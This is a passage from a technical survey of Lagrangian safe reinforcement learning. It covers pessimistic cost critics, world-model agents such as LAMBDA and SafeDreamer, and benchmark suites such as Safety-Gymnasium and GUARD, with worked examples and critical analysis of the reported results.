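Shmueli and Shperberg also ran an experiment that isolates the effect on λ. Eight StarCraft units were trained to fight with a limit of zero losses, using a learned model that predicted costs about a third too low. By the end of training, λ reached 0.22 when the researchers set it from predicted costs and 0.54 when they set it from measured costs. The team lost 2.49 units per battle with predicted costs and 2.05 with measured costs, and won 95% of its battles in both cases. With only three runs of each, the difference in losses could be due to chance, but the difference in λ was more than ten times the spread between runs.

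Because measured costs are slow to obtain for an off-policy algorithm, most of the work since 2022 has tried to correct the critic instead.

### CAL: an ensemble of cost critics

The algorithm by Wu and colleagues, conservative augmented Lagrangian or CAL, makes two changes to SAC-Lagrangian. It trains several cost critics on the same replay buffer, each starting from different random weights and learning from its own targets. Where SAC-Lagrangian uses a single predicted cost, CAL uses an upper confidence bound:

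Q_UCB = (mean of the critics' predictions) + k × (their standard deviation).

Wu and colleagues used four critics on MuJoCo tasks and six on Safety Gym, with k = 0.5 on every task but one. The bound raises the cost estimate that the dual update compares with the limit. It also steers the actor away from actions on which the critics disagree, which tend to be ones the agent has rarely tried.

Suppose four critics predict 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.6 for a policy whose true cost is 3.0. The mean is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so with k = 0.5 the bound is 2.36. This is below the limit of 2.5, so λ still falls. λ would stop falling at a k of about 0.95, and the bound would reach the true cost at a k of about 2.5. The standard deviation measures disagreement, so it doesn't reflect errors that all the critics share, and critics that learn from the same data about the same actor are likely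 to share some. On PointButton2, a Safety Gym task with rare costs, the bound didn't overestimate the cost early in training, when caution would have been most useful.

The other change is an augmented penalty, much like the one that ALGD later applied to individual actions. CAL computes one weight for a whole batch and uses it in place of λ in the actor's update:

max(0, λ + ρ(average Q_UCB − d)).

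ρ was 10 on most tasks. With λ = 0.5 and a limit of 2.5, an average bound of 2.7 raises the weight on cost to 2.5 at once, and an average bound of 2.4 reduces it to zero.

CAL's augmented penalty also makes accurate predictions more important, which is partly why CAL needs pessimistic critics. In the earlier example, with a true cost of 3.0 and a prediction of 2.2, the weight is zero when it should be 5.5, so the actor ignores cost altogether. In plain SAC-Lagrangian, the same error would only have made λ drift slowly downward.

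Wu and colleagues expect the two changes to help each other. If the penalty keeps the policy from oscillating, new data should come mostly from the region around the final policy, and the critics' estimates there should move closer together. The bound should then drop toward the true cost, which lets the agent use more of its limit. In their measurements on Hopper and PointButton2, the critics' disagreement shrank toward zero during training and the bound approached the true cost. They also prove that, with a large enough ρ, the policy and λ change more and more slowly near a local optimum, but they assume that the bound is a fixed function of the policy, so the proof doesn't cover critics that are still learning.

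### What CAL's experiments support

With k = 0, which removes the pessimism, the agent violated its limit much more and never reached a feasible policy on PointButton2 or CarButton1. Larger values of k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also held back reward. With ρ = 0, cost and reward swung severely, and too large a ρ made reward improve more slowly. Both parts matter, but the k = 0 agent kept the augmented penalty and so had the weakness described above. Pessimism may therefore help an ordinary SAC-Lagrangian agent less than these failures suggest. More critics generally meant lower cost, but the exact number made little difference on the easier tasks.

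In tests with six seeds per task, CAL did better than WCSAC, CVPO, and SAC with a PID multiplier when data were limited. It also used far fewer samples than the best on-policy algorithms, which had 5 million steps, and roughly matched their reward. The Safety Gym tasks were the modified versions from the CVPO experiments, so these results don't carry over directly to the original suite.

CAL also made many more updates per environment step, usually 20, while the baselines mostly kept their lower default rates. To check whether this explained the result, Wu and colleagues ran the baselines on two tasks with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step. More updates raised the baselines' rewards but did not help them meet the limit, so the underestimation doesn't seem to be caused by too little training.

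Li and colleagues independently tested CAL on simulated driving, with a cost limit close to zero and 2,000 test episodes per scenario. Replacing SAC-Lagrangian with CAL reduced collisions from 194 to 186 when overtaking, from 33 to 23 at an intersection and from 55 to 36 at a T-junction. At the T-junction, 17 of CAL's episodes ran out of time, while none of SAC-Lagrangian's did. These gains are modest and come from a single training run per algorithm. Li and colleagues also limited CAL to one update per step to keep it from becoming too cautious.

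Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The aim is to maximize what the advertisers pay in total, provided that each one earns its target return on the money. The platform could change the policy only once a week, after collecting 51.2 million bidding records, so a bad policy would stay in use for a long time. The results for the last two of the four weeks were:

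| Algorithm | Week 3: payments, violation rate | Week 4: payments, violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0, 22.57% | 25.61, 22.70% |
| CVPO | 25.20, 21.38% | 51.06, 20.52% |
| CUP (on-policy) | 59.47, 20.88% | 95.80, 19.50% |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 29.71, 23.12% | 58.22, 23.07% |
| CAL | 208.65, 18.15% | 226.37, 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate in both weeks, and algorithms of this kind are rarely tested on a live business. The size of its advantage is hard to judge because the payments are on a normalized scale. The 0 for WCSAC suggests that the scale doesn't start at zero payments, in which case the ratios between algorithms mean little. Even CAL missed the target return at a rate of more than 17%. The trial also provides little evidence about underestimation in particular, because the constraint was on a ratio of two critics' predictions instead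 of a total cost, and no version of CAL without the upper bound was tested.

### Extra cost near remembered accidents

An ensemble adds caution wherever its critics disagree, while MICE, a method by Gao and colleagues, adds it near states where the previous policy incurred a cost. MICE stores those states in memory. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an "intrinsic" cost, which is higher the closer they are. The cost critic then learns from the real cost plus β times the intrinsic cost.

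The factor β is meant to keep the correction from causing permanent overestimation. After each update, MICE compares the critic's prediction with the discounted cost of sampled episodes, then raises β if the prediction was too low and lowers it if it was too high. It also multiplies β by γ^n at update n. With γ = 0.99, γ^n is 0.37 at the hundredth update and 0.007 at the five hundredth, so the correction fades whether or not the critic has become accurate. The convergence proof depends on this fading and covers only problems small enough for the critic's values to be stored in a table.

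Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and to the PID Lagrangian method and trained on four Safety Gym tasks and four speed-limited MuJoCo robots, with six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. The new versions violated the limit less than the originals and earned similar or higher rewards, except where the original earned more by exceeding the limit. Their critics predicted much higher costs than the baselines' critics did, and the predictions moved toward the true cost during training. It is unclear whether the costs in the learning curves are discounted. Gao and colleagues describe them that way, but a discounted limit of 25 would allow about 250 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

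They also replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns were lower, and the agent violated its limit more often with 5 than with 3. This makes sense if the actor needs to know which states are dangerous, since a constant assigns them all the same cost. In another test, on two tasks, they used the larger of two cost predictions, whereas TD3 uses the smaller of two value predictions. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, which they attribute to correlated errors in the two critics. The errors in CAL's ensemble could be correlated too.

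The source of MICE's benefit is harder to identify, because no experiment separates its effect on the actor from its effect on the multiplier λ. The baseline's PID multiplier uses measured costs, so errors in its critic could distort only the actor's updates. MICE's multiplier uses the measured cost plus a prediction of how the next update will change it, and that prediction includes the intrinsic cost. MICE therefore makes the updates to both the actor and λ more conservative.

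### Predicting a distribution of costs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the cost critic itself in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*. Their algorithm, CDMPO, builds on MPO, and its cost critic divides the range of possible future costs into intervals and learns a probability for each. WCSAC also predicts more than the mean, but it assumes that costs follow a normal distribution and uses that distribution to limit costs in the worst episodes. CDMPO instead constrains the mean of its learned distribution. Learning the distribution is meant to make this mean more accurate, because the critic has to account for both the many episodes without accidents and the few with large costs.

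An additional term in the critic's loss lowers the predicted cost of actions in the replay buffer and raises the predicted cost of the current policy's actions. An action unlike anything in the data therefore gets a higher predicted cost than it otherwise would. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) had already trained a critic this way, alongside a Lagrange multiplier, to overestimate the probability of failure.

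CDMPO also explores cautiously. At each step it samples several candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. On CarGoal1, this had the following effect on the number of violations during training:

| Candidate actions | Additional loss term | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 109 |
| 5 | no | 74 |
| 10 | no | 60 |
| 10 | yes | 20 |

Picking the lowest of ten predictions nearly halved the violations, even though it favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The critic's ranking of the candidates must therefore have been informative despite its errors. The additional loss term then removed two thirds of the remaining violations, the clearest sign in these experiments that a pessimistic loss helps. However, these results come from one task, and CDMPO's multiplier is unusual. Its integral term is a moving average of recent violations, so by the formula in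 the text λ should decay once the violations stop, even if the task still requires a positive λ.

Li and colleagues' algorithm, COX-Q, uses an ensemble of distributional critics. Each critic predicts quantiles of the future cost, as in a later version of WCSAC. COX-Q pools the quantiles from all the critics and discards the lowest ones before computing the target. This controls the bias more finely than taking the maximum of two critics, because the designer can discard as few quantiles as necessary. On navigation tasks, though, they found that discarding too many could suppress learning, so they discarded none and used an estimate of the worst outcomes instead. Across ten seeds, the error of COX-Q's critic went to zero as training continued. The other off-policy algorithms, including CAL, ended up too cautious or had unstable estimates.

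### The price of pessimism

If the critic overestimates the cost, the agent leaves part of its limit unused. In the two-policy example, the best mixture under a limit of 25 has a return of 14.4. If the critic overestimates the cost by 5, the agent stops at a true cost of 20 and its return falls to 13.6. The loss of 0.8 is λ (0.16) times the 5 unused units, so overestimation reduces return more when the limit is tight and has no effect on it when λ is zero. If the critic underestimates the cost by 8, the agent stops at a true cost of 33, above the limit, with a return of 15.68. When an infeasible baseline has the highest reward in a results table, some of that reward may come from a critic that underestimates cost.

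Pessimism can also be harder to unlearn than optimism, because an agent that overestimates the danger of an action will avoid it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. If the agent underestimates the danger, it will try the action, incur the cost and learn from it. Gao and colleagues see an advantage in the avoidance, because the inflated predictions for avoided actions don't spread far through the critic's targets. But the agent may also never find out that a faster route is safe. CAL expands its range of behavior only as fast as the disagreement among its critics' estimates shrinks, which is one reason large values of k and ρ slow it down.

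Pessimistic critics are also useful after training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the worst-case estimate from four cost critics to decide whether an action is safe enough to take. The agent was more conservative on a HalfCheetah task, where the prediction errors were largest. Inaccurate critics probably caused some of the lost reward there, since the task was not necessarily more dangerous.

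The case for pessimism is strongest in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot run new episodes. Because it can't measure the cost of its current policy, λ has to be set from predicted costs, and no new data can correct an underestimate. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared offline algorithms on four speed-limited robots. BCQ-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a method that stays close to the actions in the data, met the limit on Walker2D but had 8 times the allowed cost on Ant, 15 times on Hopper and 64 times on HalfCheetah. CPQ, which assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, met the limit on three of the four robots, but its normalized reward on Walker2D was 0.08, compared with 0.80 for BCQ-Lagrangian.

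Guo and colleagues' own algorithm met all four limits with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. It uses the same kind of upper bound as CAL but also keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data, so the result can't be attributed to the bound alone. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply pessimism more selectively than CPQ does. They generate examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions, then train the critics to overestimate cost and underestimate reward on those examples.

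## 2022 to 2026: Lagrangian agents that learn in a world model

Off-policy algorithms reduce the number of real steps by reusing stored data. Model-based algorithms reduce it by training a network to predict how the environment responds to actions, then training the policy largely on those predictions. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021), a model-based algorithm matched model-free ones on simulated robots with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper also identifies the main difficulty, which is that a cost limit requires accurate cost estimates, but a model's errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead.

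### Training on imagined sequences

A world model predicts the next state, reward and cost from the current state and action. A latent world model first compresses each observation, often a camera image, into a much smaller state and predicts from that. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to what happens next. The compressed state also keeps information from earlier images, such as the position of a hazard that is now behind the robot and out of view.

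Training usually repeats this cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the observations, actions, rewards and costs.
2. The world model trains on stored sequences. It learns to reconstruct each observation from the compressed state and to predict the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Starting from stored states, the actor chooses actions inside the model for about 15 steps. The model supplies the resulting states, rewards and costs. Researchers call these sequences imagined.
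4. A reward critic and a cost critic estimate what would follow the last imagined step, which gives a predicted return and cost return for each sequence.
5. The actor changes to raise the predicted return minus a penalty on the predicted cost return, weighted by λ.
6. The dual update adjusts λ.

The last step can use either the imagined cost or the total cost of real episodes. Imagined cost is available at every gradient step, but if the model fails to predict hazards, λ can end up too low, as in Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft experiment. Using real episodes avoids this error but gives a slower, noisier signal, and the actor still learns from predicted costs.

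### LAMBDA: the highest cost from five models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova et al., 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which updates λ using a pessimistic estimate of imagined cost. LAMBDA estimates a probability distribution over the world model's weights from their recent values during training. For each starting state, it samples five sets of weights and generates a sequence with each. It then uses the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates. The optimistic reward estimate encourages exploration, and the pessimistic cost estimate keeps that exploration away from likely hazards.

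Suppose the five cost estimates are 18, 20, 22, 24 and 30, and the limit is 25. The average, 22.8, would lower λ, but LAMBDA uses the largest estimate, 30, and so raises it. LAMBDA penalizes the excess with an augmented Lagrangian, which has a quadratic term like CAL's. λ starts at one millionth, so the agent is almost unconstrained at first.

The tests used the six Safety Gym environments that Ray and colleagues recommend, with the usual limit of 25. LAMBDA received only 64-by-64 images from the robot's camera, while the baselines received lidar-like readings that objects do not block. LAMBDA trained for 1 million steps on the first three tasks below and 2 million on the others. The baselines trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1. Each cell gives the return relative to unconstrained PPO, then the violation.

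| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.24, 0.0 | 0.51, 0.004 | 1.077, 0.0 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.09, 0.197 | 0.119, 0.059 | 0.902, 0.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.255, 0.0 | 0.501, 0.0 | 1.284, 0.0 |
| PointPush1 | 0.185, 0.0 | 0.714, 0.0 | 0.203, 0.0 |
| PointButton1 | 0.058, 0.0 | 0.077, 0.0 | 0.287, 0.0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | −0.891, 0.293 | −1.257, 0.227 | 5.4, 0.0 |

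LAMBDA met the limit on all six tasks and got more reward than both Lagrangian baselines on five, with a tenth of the data or less on most of them. It failed on PointPush1 because the box hid the goal from the camera. LAMBDA solved the task safely after As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

The averages overstate LAMBDA's lead because of one task, DoggoGoal1. Over all six tasks, LAMBDA scores 1.526 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.111, but without DoggoGoal1 the scores are about 0.75 and 0.38. LAMBDA's actual return on DoggoGoal1 was 5.9, which implies that PPO earned only about 1.1. The baselines also did worse than in 2019, when Ray and colleagues reported 0.565 for TRPO-Lagrangian on the same six environments.

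LAMBDA was no safer per step of training, but it took far fewer steps. Its cost rate on PointGoal1 was 0.034, compared with about 0.029 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and its rate was above 0.025 on every task except PointPush1. At the PointGoal1 rates, LAMBDA's million steps included about 34,000 unsafe ones, and TRPO-Lagrangian's 10 million included about 285,000. A real robot would also spend little of the training time moving, since a million steps with the Point robot correspond to about 30 minutes of movement, while the computation took about 18 hours.

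As and colleagues also changed one part of LAMBDA at a time. Averaging the five models instead of taking the highest estimates generally gave lower returns and less safe policies, and this version failed on PointButton1. Replacing the actor with a planner that searched for action sequences in the same model worked much worse, because the planner had no critic to estimate outcomes beyond its short horizon. The full agent typically turned around until it could see the goal, while the planner seemed unable to find a goal that was out of view. Without the cost penalty, the agent usually earned about the same return but ignored the cost limit. These tests support using the highest estimates and the critics, but none compares the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

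### Safe SLAC: a latent model without imagined data

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses a latent model in a simpler way. In Safe SLAC, the model converts real stored images into compressed states, and SAC-Lagrangian learns from them without generating imagined sequences. The model still learns to predict rewards and costs, which forces the compressed states to retain information about hazards.

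Safe SLAC updates λ from the total cost of each real training episode. Hogewind and colleagues first considered using the cost critic's average prediction, as WCSAC does, but found the critic's bias large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. The corrections that TD3 uses for reward critics didn't help.

The Safe SLAC tests used the same six environments, image size and cost limit as LAMBDA's, with three seeds. Safe SLAC achieved a higher return than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 it needed about 40% more steps to reach LAMBDA's return, then continued to improve. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to Safe SLAC using more of the cost limit, which is consistent with LAMBDA's cost of 9.1 on that task, nearly two thirds below the limit. On the same hardware, a million steps on PointGoal1 took 10 hours and 14 minutes with Safe SLAC and 13 hours and 20 minutes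 with LAMBDA.

On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC achieved a far higher return than the other agents but ended slightly over the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.000006 made the robot considerably safer and lowered its return, so a latent model doesn't remove the need to tune the dual update. The paper's list of settings gives the learning rate as 0.0002, a hundred times the 0.000002 given in the text, so anyone reproducing the result would have to check the code.

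### Model-based PPO-Lagrangian and the short horizon

Jayant and Bhatnagar added a world model to PPO-Lagrangian in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*. Their agent works with lists of sensor readings, not images, so it needs no latent state. Eight networks learn to predict the next readings, and each imagined step uses one of them, chosen at random. PPO-Lagrangian trains on these imagined steps as long as the policy keeps improving in most of the networks, and then the agent collects new real data.

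Each imagined sequence covers only the first 80 steps of a 750-step episode, to limit accumulated errors. This omits most of the episode's cost, so comparing the partial cost with the full limit would make λ too low. Jayant and Bhatnagar therefore use a stricter limit, βd, in the dual update.

The obvious choice for β is 80/750, about 0.107, which turns the limit of 18 into 1.9. This still led to violations, which were attributed in the paper to errors in the model. Discounting probably contributed too. A policy exactly at the limit is unsafe on 2.4% of steps, and with γ = 0.99 these add up to only about 1.3 over 80 steps, so a threshold of 1.9 is nearly 50% too high even with a perfect model. The starting position may also matter, because the sequences begin where episodes do, with the robot clear of hazards. The final experiments used β = 0.02, which lowers the threshold to 0.36. A smaller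 β reduces both cost and reward, so the designer again has to tune a number with no direct physical meaning.

On PointGoal and CarGoal with extra hazards, the agent met the limit and matched PPO-Lagrangian's final reward after 450,000 real steps, versus about 2 million for PPO-Lagrangian. It also had about 60% fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian before convergence. These results cover eight seeds and two robots that are fairly easy to control. Training took about six hours, versus 14 minutes for PPO-Lagrangian, so the method makes sense only if real steps are hard to collect.

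The approach failed on DoggoGoal1, where its final return was −0.69, compared with 1.63 for PPO-Lagrangian and 21.3 for unconstrained PPO. LAMBDA's results imply a PPO score of about a twentieth of that, which is another reason to distrust LAMBDA's relative score on Doggo. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that a constrained agent explores less, so the model gets less varied data. In their PointGoal experiments, the model's prediction error fell faster when the agent had no cost limit.

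### SafeDreamer: a planner, a multiplier or both

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, aimed for almost no cost at all. They added a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns in a latent world model, and tested three versions:

- OSRP plans before every action. It generates hundreds of 15-step action sequences in the model, discards those with too much predicted cost, and refines the ones with the highest predicted return. It has no multiplier.
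- OSRP-Lag uses the same planner but ranks the remaining sequences by return minus λ times the predicted long-term cost. A PID multiplier follows the cost of real episodes.
- BSRP-Lag doesn't plan before acting. It trains an actor on imagined sequences with an augmented Lagrangian, as LAMBDA does, and updates λ from imagined cost.

On five camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Each agent had 2 million steps and five runs. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 at nearly zero cost. Cost fell in other simulators too:

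| Environment | Comparison: result, cost | BSRP-Lag: result, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, cost for skidding | DreamerV3: reward 775.1, 580.1 | reward 763.1, 0.04 |
| FormulaOne, cost for hitting barriers | DreamerV3: reward 32.2, 56.36 | reward 25.3, 0.43 |
| MetaDrive, cost for crashes and leaving the road | PPO with a penalty: 72% arrivals, 14.1 | 100% arrivals, 2.2 |

Driving without skidding reduced the agent's reward by less than 2%, while avoiding the barriers in FormulaOne reduced it by about a fifth. The MetaDrive result covers ten test drives on the training road, but with the other cars starting in new positions.

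The comparison with LAMBDA is uneven because the two algorithms apply the cost limit differently. Huang and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 2 for every algorithm on the camera tasks. LAMBDA compares this limit with the average predicted cost return over the 15 states of an imagined sequence, whereas BSRP-Lag compares it with the sum. BSRP-Lag's average therefore has to stay below about 0.13, which makes its constraint 15 times stricter. Huang and colleagues say they chose the sum because it brings the cost closer to zero. Some of the 94.3% reduction must come from this choice, and no experiment tests LAMBDA with an equally strict limit.

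The planner is just as strict. It multiplies a plan's average predicted cost per step by the episode length, and the plan passes only if the result is below 2. With 15-step plans and 1,000-step episodes, the plan's total predicted cost must be below 0.03, so one clearly predicted collision is enough to make a plan fail. If too few plans pass, the planner favors those with the lowest predicted cost.

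This makes the multiplier less important when the agent plans. OSRP also reached nearly zero cost without one. In OSRP-Lag, λ only affects how plans that have already passed are ranked, and it can't exceed 0.1. The published version of the PID update also accumulates increases in cost, whereas Stooke and colleagues accumulate the excess over the limit. A sum of increases can never fall, so once it passes 30, λ stays at 0.1 as a fixed penalty, even if every later episode has no cost. The code may do this differently. OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP on PointGoal2, probably because it uses the cost critic's long-term predictions.

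BSRP-Lag, by contrast, relies on the multiplier to limit cost, and did better than the planners on PointPush1. It learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push the box quickly. The planners had difficulty finding this strategy in 15-step searches. OSRP got more reward on PointButton1, where obstacles move and an up-to-date prediction helps.

In the clearest ablation, Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct images, and reward improved more slowly while cost did not fall at all. Enlarging the compressed state lowered cost, and so did giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor. Evidently, the agent can't avoid hazards that its compressed state leaves out, whatever the value of λ.

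SafeDreamer also outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and other model-free algorithms on two tasks with sensor readings instead of images. The model-free algorithms reduced cost but earned little reward, which Huang and colleagues attribute to learning by trial and error from limited data. On these tasks, however, SafeDreamer computed the cost from its predicted sensor readings instead of learning it, which requires knowing the rule that defines an unsafe step. The result shows the value of combining a model with a known cost rule, but not how PPO-Lagrangian would compare at its usual cost limit of 25 and with 10 million steps.

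### When the model misses a hazard

An agent that barely meets the usual cost limit is unsafe in 2.5% of its steps. A cost predictor that always outputs "safe" would be right 97.5% of the time, and the agent collects even fewer unsafe examples as it improves. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both give unsafe steps extra weight for this reason.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode and an agent's real cost is 50, with 20 from steps in hazards and 30 from hitting vases, but the world model predicts only the hazard cost. Imagined cost is 20, below the limit, so an update from imagined cost lowers λ. An update from real cost raises λ, but the agent can respond only by avoiding the hazards it predicts. Even if it avoids them all, the vases still add 30, which is above the limit. λ therefore keeps rising, and the agent gives up more and more reward to stay away from hazards, although the remaining cost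 comes from the vases.

Like the critics in CAL's ensemble, LAMBDA's five models can all make the same error. If none of them has learned about vases, even their highest prediction is too low.

The model can also be wrong about what happens after an accident. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot that enters a failure region that the training data barely cover. The model then predicts that the robot jumps straight to a safe state. In a Lagrangian agent, such a prediction would leave out the cost of the steps the robot would actually spend in danger.

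Some hazards don't appear in the observations. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) considers a cooking robot that has to avoid overheating but learns only from color images. The paper proposes training the model with additional sensors and making the policy more cautious where the model predicts failures less accurately. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead corrects the safety estimate during operation by comparing the model's predictions with what the robot then observes.

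### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer agents still use a multiplier. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the Lagrangian method but give the critics and cost predictors information available only in training, such as the simulator's true state. The actor receives only the observations the robot will have. They report a 136% improvement in performance over other methods that use such information, with 28% more training time.

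They also present a theorem that agents without the true state underestimate future cost. The theorem is less relevant than it sounds, because its proof treats cost like reward and assumes that the agent picks actions to maximize it. For a fixed policy, the expected cost given only the agent's observations equals the average of the expected costs over the possible true states, so there is no underestimate. A stronger, practical argument is that a predictor can't recognize a hazard from an observation that doesn't contain it.

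*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) combines a Lagrangian policy with a planner in an agent called SPOWL. Its model learns compressed states that are useful for predicting rewards, costs and future values. Unlike SafeDreamer, which depended heavily on reconstruction, it never reconstructs observations. SPOWL updates λ from the cost critic's predictions, with a strict limit of 0.1.

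SPOWL's planner looks for plans with at least as much predicted reward as the policy's own plans, on average, and no more predicted cost, instead of using a fixed cost limit. The agent carries out the planned action only if the critics also rate it at least as good as the policy's action on both reward and cost. Otherwise it follows the policy. This second check protects the agent from some bad plans, but both checks can fail together if the critics miss a hazard.

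*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the method to robots that follow instructions using camera images. It uses GRPO, a relative of PPO, to train a large vision-language-action model on sequences from a world model. It rescales reward and cost advantages separately, then combines them with a learned multiplier, much as FSRL does for PPO-Lagrangian.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy offline, on DreamerV3 sequences that start from recorded data, so its multiplier has to depend on predicted cost.

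Other work focuses on the model's uncertainty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adjusts predicted rewards and costs based on the model's uncertainty about them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that LAMBDA sacrifices the theoretical guarantees by only approximating the worst case over plausible models. Its own algorithm looks for a single policy that satisfies the cost limit in every sampled model, and the paper proves guarantees for that algorithm directly.

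## 2022 to 2026: the large benchmark suites

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduced a new algorithm and ran the Lagrangian ones as baselines. Researchers who build a benchmark suite have less reason to favor one algorithm, and they run many on the same tasks. Sven Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) was an early successor to Safety Gym. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe Bullet-Safety-Gym's robots as realistic but limited in variety, and say the suite has only navigation tasks and four constrained algorithms. Later suites added robots, algorithms or far more training steps.

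### Safety-Gymnasium and its libraries

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym after the software that linked it to the MuJoCo simulator stopped receiving updates. It kept the Point, Car and Doggo robots and added an ant and a racecar. Each robot attempts Goal, Button, Push and Circle at two levels of difficulty, which makes 40 navigation tasks. In six velocity tasks, MuJoCo robots earn reward for running and incur a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit.

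The suite came with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each in its own file. OmniSafe, from much the same team, is a more general framework for building new algorithms. The published results come from SafePO, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds.

On the 20 easier navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit on 14. The other seven constrained algorithms did so on between 7 and 11, including 8 each for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. On the 20 harder tasks, PPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit on 11.

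Its reward depended heavily on the task. On the easier Circle tasks it earned 77% to 86% as much as unconstrained PPO, but on the easier Button tasks, which have moving obstacles, it never earned more than 22%. On the harder Goal tasks, the four robots other than Point earned at most 2% of PPO's reward, so they had hardly learned to reach goals. Three of those four robots still met the limit, so meeting it does not by itself show that a robot has learned the task.

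Percentages of PPO's reward are only a rough guide, because PPO doesn't always find the highest-reward policy. On the easier Circle task with the Point robot, PPO earned 54.57, while four constrained algorithms earned more than 90.

On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. These tasks hardly distinguish the algorithms, because the speed limit largely determines the reward. With the ant, seven of the eight constrained algorithms earned between 51% and 55% of PPO's reward. Ji and colleagues write that every algorithm met the velocity limits, but their table has a few exceptions. The largest is TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 59.85 with the humanoid.

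They also recorded how often each algorithm was far above or below the limit during training. PPO-Lagrangian swung between the two more than CPO did, and the PID multiplier reduced the time spent far above the limit. But the PID version ended within the limit on only 9 of the 20 easier navigation tasks, compared with 14 for the ordinary version.

MAPPO-Lagrangian had a cost below 1 on six of eight multi-agent velocity tasks, so it again left nearly all of its cost limit unused. SafePO's settings give the multiplier a learning rate of 0.78 and a starting value of 0.00001. If these settings are correct, the multiplier didn't start at 0.78, so a slow decline from that value can't explain the low costs.

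### GUARD: a limit of zero

Zhao and colleagues tested how the algorithms perform on nine robots with different kinds of bodies, including a drone and two arms fixed to a base. The robots had to reach goals, push a ball, chase moving targets or defend an area. The environments contained stationary hazards and "ghosts" that moved slowly toward the robot. Every algorithm was a version of TRPO with the same network size. Each ran with two seeds for 6 million steps, or 30 million for the ant and the two-legged walker.

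The cost limit was zero, which no algorithm reached on most tasks. As in the tests on the ANYmal robot, the dual update could therefore raise λ but never lower it. These are some of the results for reaching goals among eight hazards, with the reward followed by the cost:

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2, 7.5 | 25.5, 2.5 | 25.9, 3.2 |
| Ant | 59.4, 8.0 | 35.0, 2.8 | 60.2, 8.1 |
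| Humanoid | 11.7, 8.2 | 6.1, 7.7 | 12.0, 6.1 |
| Arm with 3 joints | 19.9, 23.9 | 6.1, 2.1 | 16.3, 22.1 |
| Arm with 6 joints | 4.4, 15.0 | 1.2, 6.9 | 4.4, 13.0 |
| Drone | 19.6, 1.7 | 17.5, 1.0 | 18.4, 1.0 |

Unconstrained TRPO would have met the usual limit of 25 with all six of these robots, so the experiment measures how far an algorithm can reduce a cost that is already fairly low. TRPO-Lagrangian generally reduced it more than CPO did. It cut the cost by about two thirds with the point robot and the ant, but the ant's reward fell by 41%. With the humanoid, the reward fell by almost half and the cost barely decreased.

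Zhao and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods were the safest group overall but struggled to earn reward with the arms. Their group includes TRPO-IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier and performed worst, so the group's average understates how well the multiplier methods performed. Even so, TRPO-Lagrangian earned less than a third of TRPO's reward with either arm.

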